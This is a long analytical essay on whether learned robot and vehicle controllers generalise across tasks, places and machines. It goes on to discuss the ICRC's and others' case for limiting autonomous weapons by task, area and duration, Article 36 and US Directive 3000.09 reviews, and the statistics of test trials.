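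Large training sets also make it harder to tell whether a task is new. Ai and colleagues acknowledge this, and designed some instructions to contradict what the robot had always done, such as putting dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish container. The model followed such instructions much better than its predecessors did. This is good evidence that it was using the words of the instruction, since copying its training data would have produced the opposite result.

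### New machines

Eight months after the 2025 imitation-learning survey found no generalisation between robots of different configurations, Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded T-shirts on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding anything. The UR5e arms are longer and heavier than most of those in the company's data, and their position beside the table requires a different way of folding. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the model succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The company says this matched experienced human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

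This is a substantial advance, but the survey drew attention to robots with different numbers of independently moving parts. The arms in the π0.7 experiments all had two-fingered grippers, and a UR5e has six joints, like the company's other arms. Software could also convert a desired hand position into joint angles, which hides some of the differences between arms, much as shared controls did for SPARC's racing cars. The folding result suggests that a policy could transfer between similar vehicles, but it offers little evidence about transfer from wheeled vehicles to legged ones.

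Some apparent transfers between machines involve two separate policies. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes TENa, a training method for a robot that rides like a bicycle. The researchers used the same method to train a separate policy for a simulated ANYmal, the four-legged robot mentioned earlier. The simulated robot mastered 8 of 12 obstacle courses at the highest difficulty, with a success rate above 95 per cent. Apart from using standard settings for four-legged robots, the researchers adjusted only the length of each training run.

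The method therefore suited two very different bodies, which would save a developer a lot of work. But the second robot had its own policy, and test results from the bicycle did not apply to it. The researchers did not expect the four-legged version to work on a real robot without further changes.

### Adding simulation to real recordings

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, compared three ways of training π0.5 to pick up an object and put it in a bowl. The first used only real recordings, 20 to 50 for each task. The second added 1,000 simulated recordings. The third then added reinforcement learning in simulation, while continuing to train on the real recordings to preserve what the policy had learned from them. The table gives success rates on a real robot arm.

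| Training | Familiar conditions | New objects | New starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 71.9% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Real and simulated recordings | 68.8% | 31.3% | 55.0% |
| Both, followed by practice in simulation | 81.3% | 56.3% | 70.0% |

The best method beat real recordings alone by 9 percentage points under familiar conditions and by 31 points with new objects, so a buyer who tested only familiar conditions would have missed most of the benefit. The figures for new starting positions are rough because the test had only 20 combinations of object and position. Across four tasks under ordinary test conditions, average success rose from 27 per cent with real recordings to 46 per cent with simulated recordings added, and to 66 per cent with practice.

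This experiment is also relevant to TIAMAT's hypothesis. The simulator did not reproduce real materials or lighting, but it was very useful when combined with a few dozen real recordings. When the team removed the real recordings from the practice stage, success fell from 81 to 40 per cent. Simulation was nearly useless without any real recordings. Success fell to 6 per cent when the team removed them from both stages, and a policy that practised in simulation with many different table and background textures, but no real recordings, succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

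TIAMAT could still do better, because it uses several kinds of simulator and shared meanings, while Shi and colleagues varied the appearance of one simulator. TIAMAT's robots will also have hours of real practice. But Shi and colleagues matched their simulator's camera angle and robot movements to the real setup, which would be harder to do for an unknown base.

The results are encouraging where data are scarce. In a drawer-opening task, 20 real recordings combined with simulated practice worked at least as well as 200 recordings with either of the other methods. The army in the patrol example could easily record 20 successful deliveries of ammunition.

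### Military software for any vehicle

DARPA has made the broadest claim for military software that works on many machines. Its RACER programme, which began in 2021, developed software for driving off-road without satellite navigation or a planned route. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) states that users can now apply the software to any vehicle with suitable sensors. At least two companies, Field AI and Overland AI, have grown out of this work, and DARPA invites private investors to adapt the software for farming, construction and mining.

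DARPA describes trials on two platforms. In October 2025, army engineers in Texas used a heavy tracked vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The following month, soldiers sent light vehicles, based on a commercial off-road buggy, on long-range reconnaissance during an exercise in California. The missions differed, but the software's main task in both was probably driving across rough ground. The trials are therefore better evidence of reuse on a new platform than of reuse for a new task.

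Two machines that run software with the same product name may not share a policy. They share one only if the same trained network, with the same weights, runs on both. DARPA calls the software a "stack" of algorithms, datasets and neural networks. A supplier can keep the route planner, the operator's screen and the training tools, but replace the network that judges the terrain or the model of how the vehicle turns.

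| What the machines share | Example | Same trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | RACER on heavy and light vehicles | DARPA does not specify |
| Training method | TENa on a bicycle robot and ANYmal | No |
| Learned policy | π0.7 on different robot arms | Yes |

Sharing software can save years of engineering and simplify maintenance, even if every vehicle needs its own network. But a buyer must know which parts changed before using one vehicle's test results to assess another. Ukrainian companies that fit stand-alone guidance software to several drones should face the same question. The X-62A flights do not show whether test results carry over between vehicles, because they tested several developers' policies on one aircraft.

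Stuart Young, RACER's programme manager, says that retraining for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. This would be a major practical gain and close to TIAMAT's goal, though it implies that new terrain can still require retraining. DARPA's account includes praise from a sergeant who used the system, but no success rates, distances driven between human interventions, or scores from before and after retraining. So far, only DARPA's own statements and two examples support the claim that the software suits any ground vehicle.

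### Rare events, scarce data and irreversible errors

Judging by these results, broad training would probably help the patrol vehicle at a new base with familiar kinds of fence, road and building. The vehicle might also carry out a new job that combines skills it already has, if its users had time to test the instructions. Moving the policy to a similar vehicle looks possible, perhaps after some retraining. The experiments do not show that the same trained policy could control a four-legged robot.

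The experiments had too few trials to measure rare failures. Shi and colleagues made at most 64 attempts at each task in their main comparison, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would probably not have appeared. More training data would not necessarily prevent such failures, because even 10,000 training sites would include only about ten examples of a condition found at one site in 1,000. Developers can generate more examples in simulation, but only of conditions they have thought of.

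None of the experiments included an opponent looking for weak points. Greater variety may remove many of the weak points an enemy could exploit, but the superhuman Go programs show that broad competence can still leave some. SRI and DARPA both want systems that can cope with adversaries. To test this, the TIAMAT competitions would need teams that try to make the robots fail.

Data for military tasks will also remain uneven. An army can record thousands of hours of driving in peacetime, but it cannot record a future enemy's equipment or decoys. The π0.7 data came from ordinary homes, robots and the web, which offer many examples of cooking and folding. There is probably far less footage of minefields filmed from vehicles, and armed forces may not be willing to share what they have.

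Learning from mistakes becomes harder when the mistakes are irreversible. Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 partly on failed attempts by earlier models, which did little harm beyond wasting time and leaving laundry badly folded. An army could safely collect failures in driving or moving supplies on a closed range. For choosing targets, it would have to rely on simulated failures or recorded images, because each real failure could kill someone. The 80 per cent success rate in the shirt-folding test is impressive for a new machine, but one attempt in five still failed.

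## The humanitarian case for limits on task, place and time

An army that reuses a learned controller for patrols risks losing a vehicle, but reusing one to choose targets endangers people who had no part in the decision. The Red Cross, UN researchers and arms-control groups therefore want armed forces to use autonomous weapons only for certain tasks, in limited areas and for limited periods. Their main argument is about predictability, whereas most tests measure success rates.

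### Reliability and predictability

In its 2019 report on human control, the ICRC defined reliability as how consistently a weapon works as intended, without failures, and predictability as how well a user can foresee what the weapon will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. Predictability in the narrow sense means knowing how the weapon carries out its task, and in the broad sense it means knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in a particular situation.

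An anti-personnel mine is highly reliable if it detonates every time something heavy enough presses on it. It is also predictable in the narrow sense that its rule is simple. But the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it, or when, so its effects are highly unpredictable. The ICRC blames this for the mines' indiscriminate effects, which led states to ban them by treaty in 1997. The ICRC's other example is a drone that circles until it detects a certain type of radar and then dives at it. Even if the drone recognises the signal perfectly, its user doesn't know which radar it will hit or whether civilians will be nearby.

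Machine learning can remove narrow predictability as well, because nobody can state a trained network's rule in a sentence.

Most of the results described so far concern reliability more than predictability. For example, a commander who knows only the limit on the patrol vehicle's average cost cannot predict what will happen at the next base.

### The argument of 2019

The ICRC's argument starts from the premise that a system's predictability depends on its design, its environment, how it interacts with that environment, and how complex its task is. Airspace, for example, is generally simpler than a city street, which is one reason it is much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car.

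A system that is predictable in one environment may therefore become unpredictable if that environment changes or if its users take it somewhere else. Experiments support the premise that this can happen, but they also show that it does not always happen. The specialised quadcopter policies crashed almost every time on another drone, but the racing policy SPARC performed almost as well after an update changed how its cars behaved. Users cannot tell which will happen until they test the system in the new conditions.

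The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every possible input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. The case for limits depends on this premise, because if testing could cover everything, an army could test a design once and then use it for any task, in any place and at any time.

The legal premise is that attackers must be able to foresee the effects of their weapons. Under the laws of war, people who plan or carry out an attack must direct it only at military targets, take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call it off if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Following these rules requires some forecast of what the weapon will hit. The forecast can be imperfect, and *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, sets the standard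 at "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects.

The ICRC concluded that states should agree limits on autonomy in weapons. Restricting the task, the environment, the area and the duration makes the consequences of using a weapon easier to foresee. A simple model shows why area and duration matter. Suppose civilian vehicles that resemble the target enter each square kilometre at random, once every 50 hours on average. If a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for t hours, the probability that at least one such vehicle enters is

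P = 1 − e^(−0.02At)

A weapon that strikes every vehicle it meets, as a mine does, would have about a 1 per cent chance of striking a civilian vehicle if it searched one square kilometre for half an hour. If it searched ten square kilometres for five hours, the chance would be 63 per cent. A weapon that attacked only 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles it met would have about a 1 per cent chance of striking one during the longer search, provided it remained that accurate across the larger area.

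The argument is a good reason to have limits, but it does not establish how much predictability is enough, so it cannot determine how strict the limits should be. The ICRC raised this problem itself, using the example of a self-driving car whose software labels an object "94% pedestrian". It asked whether the figure would have to be 99.9 per cent, and how anyone could be certain of having reached it.

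Civilian engineers already limit where machines may work. An industrial robot moves very predictably, but it endangers anyone who walks into its path. Factories therefore put it behind a barrier, and it must stop if anyone enters. The ICRC argued that standards for human control of weapons should be at least as strict as civilian ones. An army can sometimes fence off the area around a weapon, but not most of a battlefield.

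### How the position developed from 2016 to 2026

Most of this reasoning was already in the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a paper for a UN meeting of experts. The paper compared a stationary missile-defence system with a weapon that moves over a wide area. The first performs a single task, against a limited type of target, in uncluttered surroundings and for a short time. The second performs several tasks against different targets in cluttered surroundings. The ICRC thought a legal assessment might find the first weapon predictable enough and reach a very different conclusion about the second. It expected predictability to fall as weapons became more mobile, adapted more to their surroundings or worked in swarms. At that stage it set out several broad approaches for states, including stronger national reviews of new weapons.

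By 2019 the ICRC could show that the limits it wanted resembled existing practice. SIPRI's survey had found 49 weapon systems that met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Such weapons mainly defended ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles. They attacked objects, usually operated autonomously for limited periods, and almost always had a human supervisor. The Russian drones that reportedly pick their own targets in Ukrainian cities depart from nearly all of these restrictions.

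The 2020 report sorted the possible limits into three types. The first two columns below summarise these types, and the last column applies them to reuse.

| Control over | Examples | How a move can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's settings | Permitted targets, area and duration, automatic shut-off | A target profile that matched only military vehicles in one region may match farm vehicles in another |
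| The environment | Exclusion zones, barriers, warnings | A navy can declare an exclusion zone at sea, but an army can rarely empty a city |
| Supervision | Watching the weapon, vetoing an attack, switching the weapon off | Jamming or hills may cut the radio link |

Boulanin and colleagues expected nearly every use to require all three types of control, with one applied more strictly where another is weak. For example, a weapon that may lose its radio link needs a narrower target profile or a shorter running time. The experts they consulted disagreed about whether better technology could eventually replace human judgement, but both sides accepted all three types as a minimum.

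Supervision can require many people. The report cites a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

Ten drones with one weapon each would need 21 people. Armies often want autonomy so that fewer operators can run more machines, and this limit would remove much of that benefit.

In May 2021 the ICRC formally called for new binding rules. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This went further than in 2016, when unpredictability had been a reason for concern. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them.

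The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly repeated the call for both bans in August 2026. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a weapon can count as unpredictable either by design or during use. The same design could therefore be legal at one site and banned at another. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes a description of unpredictable weapons as those whose operators "cannot adequately predict" the effects of force. The threshold for "adequately" remains as open as it was in 2019.

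In a working paper that same month, the ICRC became more specific about targets, recommending that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature. An incoming missile or a warship meets this test. A house that enemy troops are using does not, because it is a lawful target only while they use it. In March 2026 the ICRC had argued that such cases depend on "nuanced, context-dependent cues" that are poorly suited to general target profiles. If investigators are right that the developers trained the drone in Zaporizhzhia to attack propane tanks at petrol stations, the proposed rule would also have excluded that target, however well the drone recognised it.

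On 20 November 2026, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Four days later, in *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) addressed the UN Security Council with the message that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

Holland Michel's 2021 report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that autonomous systems need suitable data, but that battlefields are harsh, changeable and hostile, and vary more than any sample of data developers use to build and test a system. Some of what the system meets will therefore fall outside that sample, causing failures that people can be sure will happen but cannot describe beforehand. Holland Michel calls these failures "known unknowns".

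These two claims are consistent, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose 1,000 rare conditions each cause a failure, and each arises independently on one mission in 100,000. Over 1,000 missions, any particular condition has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing, but the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of having none is less than one in 20,000. If developers found and fixed 100 of the conditions, the expected number of failures would still be nine.

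Limits on use reduce the risk even if nobody has identified the fault. Halving the number of missions halves the expected number of failures, and keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces the harm from each failure. Moving the weapon to a new kind of environment increases the risk, because it may add an unknown number of rare conditions in which the weapon fails.

However, aircraft and other complex machines also fail unexpectedly on occasion, and armies still use them. The argument therefore justifies limits whose strictness depends on how often a weapon fails and how much harm a failure would do, but it cannot justify a ban by itself.

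### New surroundings, human targets and policing

The ICRC's 2019 report lists "transfer context bias", the use of an algorithm outside the context its developers designed it for, among the ways an algorithm can go wrong. But a weapon can have worse effects in a new place even if the task and the machine stay the same and the software works perfectly. Suppose a navy takes a gun that shoots down missiles at sea and installs it beside a city. It may hit every missile, but the debris will now fall on houses instead of water. A test that counted only interceptions would show no loss of performance.

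Targeting people is a different task from targeting objects, even if the army uses the same camera, gun and tracking software. A warship remains a military target until it is sunk or surrenders, but a soldier may be wounded or surrender within seconds, and a civilian may join the fighting and then stop. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that controls on a weapon's settings and environment could ever be enough when the targets are people, and they expect such weapons to need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances. A design's success against missiles or tanks is therefore almost no evidence that it could lawfully select people as targets.

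The ICRC's warning that a software upgrade could make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous is most relevant to this kind of reuse. In 2019 some countries had "sentry" guns at borders and perimeters that found and selected people by themselves but needed a person's permission to fire. Manufacturers had also offered versions that could attack without permission. An upgrade would only have to remove the need for permission, and an inspector would see no difference from the outside.

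A weapon may become autonomous in effect even without an upgrade. Boulanin and colleagues point out that this can happen when its operator rubber-stamps the targets it proposes. To tell whether a person controls the weapon, an inspector would have to know how long the operator has to decide, what they can see, and how often they reject a target.

Moving a design from war to policing also changes what counts as success. In war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat. Under human rights law, police may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Software that recognised every armed person correctly could therefore be useful to an army and still select people whom the police must not shoot. The error would lie in the rule for when to attack, so better image recognition would not correct it.

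In 2019 the ICRC listed a shift of such systems into law enforcement as a possible development, and in 2026 the campaign group Privacy International raised concern that they could spread to policing and borders. Some of the sentry guns already stood at borders, which makes this plausible, but they are not evidence that any police force lets a machine decide to fire.

### A limit on use rather than on reuse

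The ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the SIPRI–ICRC report all focus on what a weapon may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and who supervises it. None of the proposals described here would forbid the reuse of a design as such. Under such rules, an army could use one design at 50 bases if its use at each base met the conditions. A new design would have to meet the same conditions even to be used once.

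The proposed ban on targeting people comes closest to a direct limit, because it would rule out one form of reuse regardless of test results. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would also prevent an army from, for example, retraining a tank-hunting drone to attack pick-up trucks that enemy troops had borrowed.

Regulating use is probably better than banning reuse. A ban could push armies to write new software for each mission, and new software has no record of past failures. A ban would also require a definition of "one design", which would be hard to write for networks that engineers retrain every few weeks. Rules on use don't need that definition, but they require someone to check the conditions again each time the system is used.

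### If controllers generalised much better

Boulanin and colleagues describe some experts who believe that technology is the only limit to autonomy. If a controller worked equally well everywhere, moving it would not make it less predictable, and a central premise of the 2019 argument would be false. Recent results from large robot policies strengthen this objection.

Supporters of limits should accept part of it. In the model of civilian vehicles above, cutting wrongful attacks from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would let the weapon search ten times the area at the same risk. Anyone who wants limits only because of the risk of error should therefore agree to looser limits for a weapon that makes fewer errors.

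But the weapon's makers would have to demonstrate its lower error rate in the conditions of use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon errs in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. They would need about 3,000 more for each additional environment assessed separately, and an enemy looking for weak points could still make the result irrelevant.

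Even with perfect recognition, the user of a radar-hunting drone doesn't know which target it will strike, or when. This matters little in an empty desert where every radar is a lawful target, but it matters more where an attack could harm civilians, because the user has to weigh that harm against the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plans as well as on what a camera can see. For example, destroying a bridge may be useful in the morning but pointless by the afternoon, once the enemy has crossed. A commander could send the weapon updated orders, but that is a form of human control and requires a working link. Boulanin and colleagues report that many experts think calculations can inform this judgement but cannot replace it.

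The ICRC argues in a 2026 advocacy paper that the risks of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them widely. This is a good reason to agree limits early rather than wait to see how well controllers generalise, but it doesn't justify making every limit permanent. A treaty could let states revise limits on area and duration as evidence accumulates.

### Comparing machines with soldiers and commanders

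Human soldiers are unpredictable too, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfect predictability from machines while accepting human errors. Soldiers get tired, panic and misidentify targets, and people have a poor record of supervising machines. Boulanin and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, in 1988, as a case of operators placing too little trust in an automated system. They also cite two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence units hit friendly forces because the operators could not regain an understanding of the situation in time.

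The comparison depends on where each of them works, however. Suppose a soldier wrongly attacks in 2 per cent of encounters everywhere, while a machine does so in 1 per cent of encounters in familiar conditions and 10 per cent in unfamiliar ones. If u is the share of encounters in unfamiliar conditions, the machine makes fewer errors only if

0.01(1 − u) + 0.10u < 0.02

which means that u must be below about 11 per cent. An army that wanted the benefit of the machine's lower error rate would therefore have a reason to limit where it used the machine. The objection is effective against a complete ban based on errors, but it does not remove the case for limits.

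A commander can also order soldiers to stop, ask them to explain their actions and punish them for crimes. In 2016 the ICRC said that legal duties belong to people and cannot be transferred to a machine. This is a reason to keep a responsible person in charge, but it is not evidence that a machine would make more mistakes.

Armed forces may reply that commanders can judge each situation better than treaty drafters can, because a commander knows whether a valley is empty and whether the weapon's target profile suits it. Boulanin and colleagues accept much of this. They found no single combination of controls that suits every situation, and thought that rules specifying human control in technical detail could be counterproductive. For example, a fixed limit of 30 minutes might be too long in a market town and needlessly short in mid-ocean.

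But the commander makes this judgement when activating the weapon, and the valley may not stay empty. Boulanin and colleagues treat activation as the start of the attack, because from then on anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger. Limits on area and duration help ensure the commander's assessment is still correct when the weapon fires. Besides knowing the valley, the commander needs test results that show how the weapon behaves in such a place. According to the ICRC's 2016 paper, commanders who knowingly use a weapon whose effects they cannot predict may be criminally responsible for serious violations that follow. Clear limits could therefore protect commanders as well as civilians.

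### Objections that perfect generalisation would not answer

Some opponents would object to autonomous attacks on people even if the machines never made a mistake. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish ethical arguments about results from those about the process of deciding. If only results matter, a machine would be preferable to a soldier if it harmed fewer civilians. Those who argue from process hold that a person must make any decision to kill, be able to give reasons for it, and answer for it. A perfect machine would still select its victims by comparing sensor readings with a profile, without anyone having considered the particular person.

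The same report describes a loss of discretion. A soldier may choose not to shoot a lawful target, out of mercy or because it seems unnecessary. Developers could program a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but such rules would cover only the reasons for restraint that they had thought of. In principle, a much better system might recognise more reasons, but it still wouldn't satisfy people who think that mercy has to be a human choice.

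The usual counter-argument is that killing in war is already anonymous. An artillery crew may never see the people it hits, and being killed by a shell is not obviously more dignified than being killed on the basis of an algorithm's output. Supporters of the process argument can answer that the crew, or whoever gave the order, chose that place and time. But Boulanin and colleagues concede that similar concerns may arise with ordinary weapons, for instance when people rely too heavily on a mobile phone signal to decide whom to attack. The objection is therefore to a way of making decisions, and it may also apply to a human operator who follows the data without thinking.

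Campaigners give this argument more weight than the one about predictability. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, warns that talks focused on legal compliance may play down the broader importance of human control. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, adds a concern about fairness. Its author, who has experience of humanitarian work in the Global South, expects automated force to do the most harm to those least able to build or resist it. Better generalisation could make this worse, because well-equipped armies could use their machines in more places.

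The UN and the ICRC also warned in an earlier joint appeal that autonomous weapons may lower the threshold for conflict by creating a perception of reduced risk to soldiers and civilians, according to the Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. If the weapons did reduce the risk, leaders might be more willing to fight, and total harm could rise even as the harm in each attack fell. This is a forecast about political decisions, so tests of the weapons cannot confirm or refute it.

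The ethical arguments lead to different limits from the argument about predictability. If unpredictability were the only problem, an army could use a perfect controller as freely in a city as in a desert. Boulanin and colleagues note that a strict version of the process argument would rule out almost all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as missiles and drones. It would rule out a weapon that selects people, however well the weapon performed in trials and however tightly its place and time of use were limited.

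## Approving a system for one use and again for another

Limits on how an army may use a weapon have little effect unless someone checks each new use against them. Government lawyers check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and military testers check whether it works, usually before it enters service. The rules are much less clear about what to check when the army later sends the weapon somewhere new, gives it another job or retrains its software.

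### Legal review under Article 36

The main legal duty is in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and almost all European countries. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not.

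The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. The Red Cross argues that every state needs such reviews, because a state that buys weapons without checking them cannot be sure of obeying the laws of war. Türkiye took a narrower view in September 2026, when its delegate told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that each state should conduct reviews "in accordance with its own obligations", according to a United Nations transcript. Campaigners had objected to similar wording in an earlier draft. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out that these reviews are already a legal obligation for many states.

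A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a bullet, the design and a few firing tests provide most of the answers. An autonomous weapon's effects depend on what its sensors encounter, so the reviewer also needs test results from surroundings like those where the army will use it.

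The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol explains that the review covers the use a state expects at the time, and that the state need not foresee every misuse. Approving a radar-hunting drone for an empty desert therefore does not settle whether it would be lawful beside a busy port. A careful reviewer would make the desert setting a condition of the approval.

Article 36 sets no procedure or maximum failure rate, and it does not oblige a state to publish its findings. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing review process. The timing of reviews is another weakness. At a March 2026 briefing listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, SIPRI researchers said that states conduct legal reviews and assurance during procurement. If a supplier retrains a policy two years after delivery, the procurement team may no longer be involved.

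### What counts as a new weapon

The Protocol does not define "new". In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the Red Cross extends the duty to review to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. This guidance covers some kinds of reuse better than others.

The need for a new review is clearest when a system's task changes. If an army retrains a tank-hunting drone to attack people, the earlier review covered the wrong targets, and the state has arguably adopted a new means or method of warfare. A new environment is harder to classify because the machine and its software are unchanged, so a government could say it has no new weapon to review. But the ordinary rules on attacks would still require commanders to be able to foresee the drone's effects, and the earlier review would not help them much.

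Retraining a system for the same task is an intermediate case, because every number in the network may change while its stated function stays the same. States have not agreed how to handle this. When they discussed the expert group's report in September 2026, the US delegate listed "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed" among the topics that needed more time, and France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, according to a United Nations transcript.

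A sensible test would be whether the change undermines the evidence for the previous approval. Retraining the recognition network would do so, at least until testers had repeated the main trials, but changing the colour of the operator's screen would not. A full review of every version may be impossible in a war like Ukraine's, where developers retrain as conditions change. If a legal review takes three months and the front changes every month, each version will be out of date before its review is finished.

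A state could instead approve a retraining procedure, with a fixed set of tests that each new version must pass and a list of things that developers may not change. This would be much faster, but small losses could add up. If each update may lower accuracy by half a percentage point, ten updates could lower it by five. Testers would therefore have to compare each version with the one the lawyers originally reviewed, as well as with the previous one.

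Networks of sensors and weapons are also difficult to review. The expert group's September text treats an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording could cover equipment that is not itself a weapon, merely because it may feed data into an attack, and that states might then have to review that equipment under Article 36. The combination may also change from one attack to the next. An army with ten sensors, five analysis programs and four weapons could form 200 chains of one of each, and nobody will review each chain as a separate weapon.

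### The US directive

The US Department of Defense has more detailed rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The provisions described here are from the January 2023 edition, which replaced one from 2012. The Pentagon can amend its directives without a vote in Congress, so a developer working in December 2026 would need to check which edition applies.

Under the 2023 edition, testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary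 of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive is more explicit than Article 36 about later changes. Developers must retest modified software to check that its safety features still work, and must also test any new operating state, including one that results from machine learning. A modified version of an approved weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from the approved ones.

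| Change | Article 36 | Directive 3000.09, 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| New environment, same software | No clear duty to review again | New senior review if the difference is substantial |
| New task or type of target | Probably a new means or method of warfare | New senior review if the difference is substantial |
| Retrained policy, same task | Unsettled unless its function changes | New tests, and senior review if the algorithms differ substantially |

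The directive covers all the forms of reuse relevant here, but its effect depends almost entirely on the word "substantially", which the department interprets for itself. Outsiders rarely see the test results.

### What 300 trials can show

Arithmetic partly determines how much testing is needed. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, that chance falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. About 300 trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to 473.

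Suppose an army wants to use one policy in five environments, for four tasks and in three seasons. That makes 60 combinations, and testing each one separately would require about 18,000 trials in total. At 20 trials a day, testing would take 900 days, and any retraining in that time would cast doubt on the earlier results.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|
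| Average failure rate across the 60 combinations is below 1% | 299 |
| Failure rate is below 1% in each combination, judged separately | 17,940 |
| Failure rate is below 1% in all 60 at once | 42,360 |

The last row accounts for the chance of passing by luck. A system that failed exactly 1 per cent of the time everywhere would still pass about three of the 60 separate tests. Testers need 706 trials in each test to be 95 per cent sure of approving none of the 60 wrongly.

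Requiring zero failures would also reject good systems. A system that failed on average once in 1,000 trials would be ten times better than required, but it would fail a single 299-trial test about a quarter of the time. In 18,000 trials it would fail about 18 times. Testers should therefore decide beforehand how many failures they will accept, and plan more trials to allow for them.

A limit of 1 per cent may also be far too high. An army might accept that limit if the failure is a patrol vehicle missing a stretch of fence. If the failure is an attack on a civilian car, an army that carried out 1,000 attacks could expect up to ten of them to be on civilian cars.

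### When testers may pool results

Testers could run five trials in each of the 60 combinations, or 300 in total. If the system never failed, they could conclude that its average failure rate, with every combination counted equally, was below 1 per cent. That average would be useful to an army that expected to meet the combinations equally often. But the same results would be compatible with a failure rate of 45 per cent in one combination, provided the system never failed in the others. The average would therefore be of almost no use to an army that operated all its vehicles in that one combination.

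Pooling gives stronger evidence if testers have good reason to think a difference has no effect. For example, a policy that steers by laser scanner may perform equally well by day and by night, and testers could check this with a modest number of paired trials. With learned policies, testers should not rely on human judgements of similarity, as the crashes of the specialised quadcopter policies showed.

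Statisticians can also assume that each factor contributes separately to the risk. The 60 combinations then require only ten estimates: a baseline, four for the other environments, three for the other tasks and two for the other seasons. But this assumption excludes faults that arise only when factors combine, which are the kind an army most needs to find. For example, a vehicle may cope with forests and with winter, but fail in a winter forest because bare branches confuse its scanner.

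Repeated trials under the same conditions provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose testers run 30 trials on each of ten days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1 because the light, ground and battery hardly change. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.9. The 300 trials therefore provide about as much evidence as 77 independent ones, and a record of no failures supports a failure rate below about 4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Spreading the same number of trials over more days would cost more but provide better evidence.

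Finally, all the trials have to use the same version of the system, so testers could not simply add up results like those from the X-62A's dogfights.

### What simulation adds to the count

A simulator can run 18,000 trials overnight, but the result is a failure rate for the simulated system. To use it for the real one, testers need evidence that the two agree. A real failure can happen only if the simulated run also fails or if simulation and reality disagree, so

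real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the simulated failure rate is 0.2 per cent. The testers recreate 300 real trials in the simulator, and the two agree on success or failure every time. At 95 per cent confidence, the rate of disagreement is below 1 per cent, so the real failure rate is below about 1.2 per cent. That limit is slightly worse than the one the 300 real trials would support by themselves.

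Simulation reduces the number of real trials needed only under a further assumption, such as that the simulator is equally accurate in all 60 combinations. The 300 paired trials could then support claims about every combination. This assumption is risky, as the Abu Dhabi racing drone shows. Its simulator predicted lap times much better than crashes.

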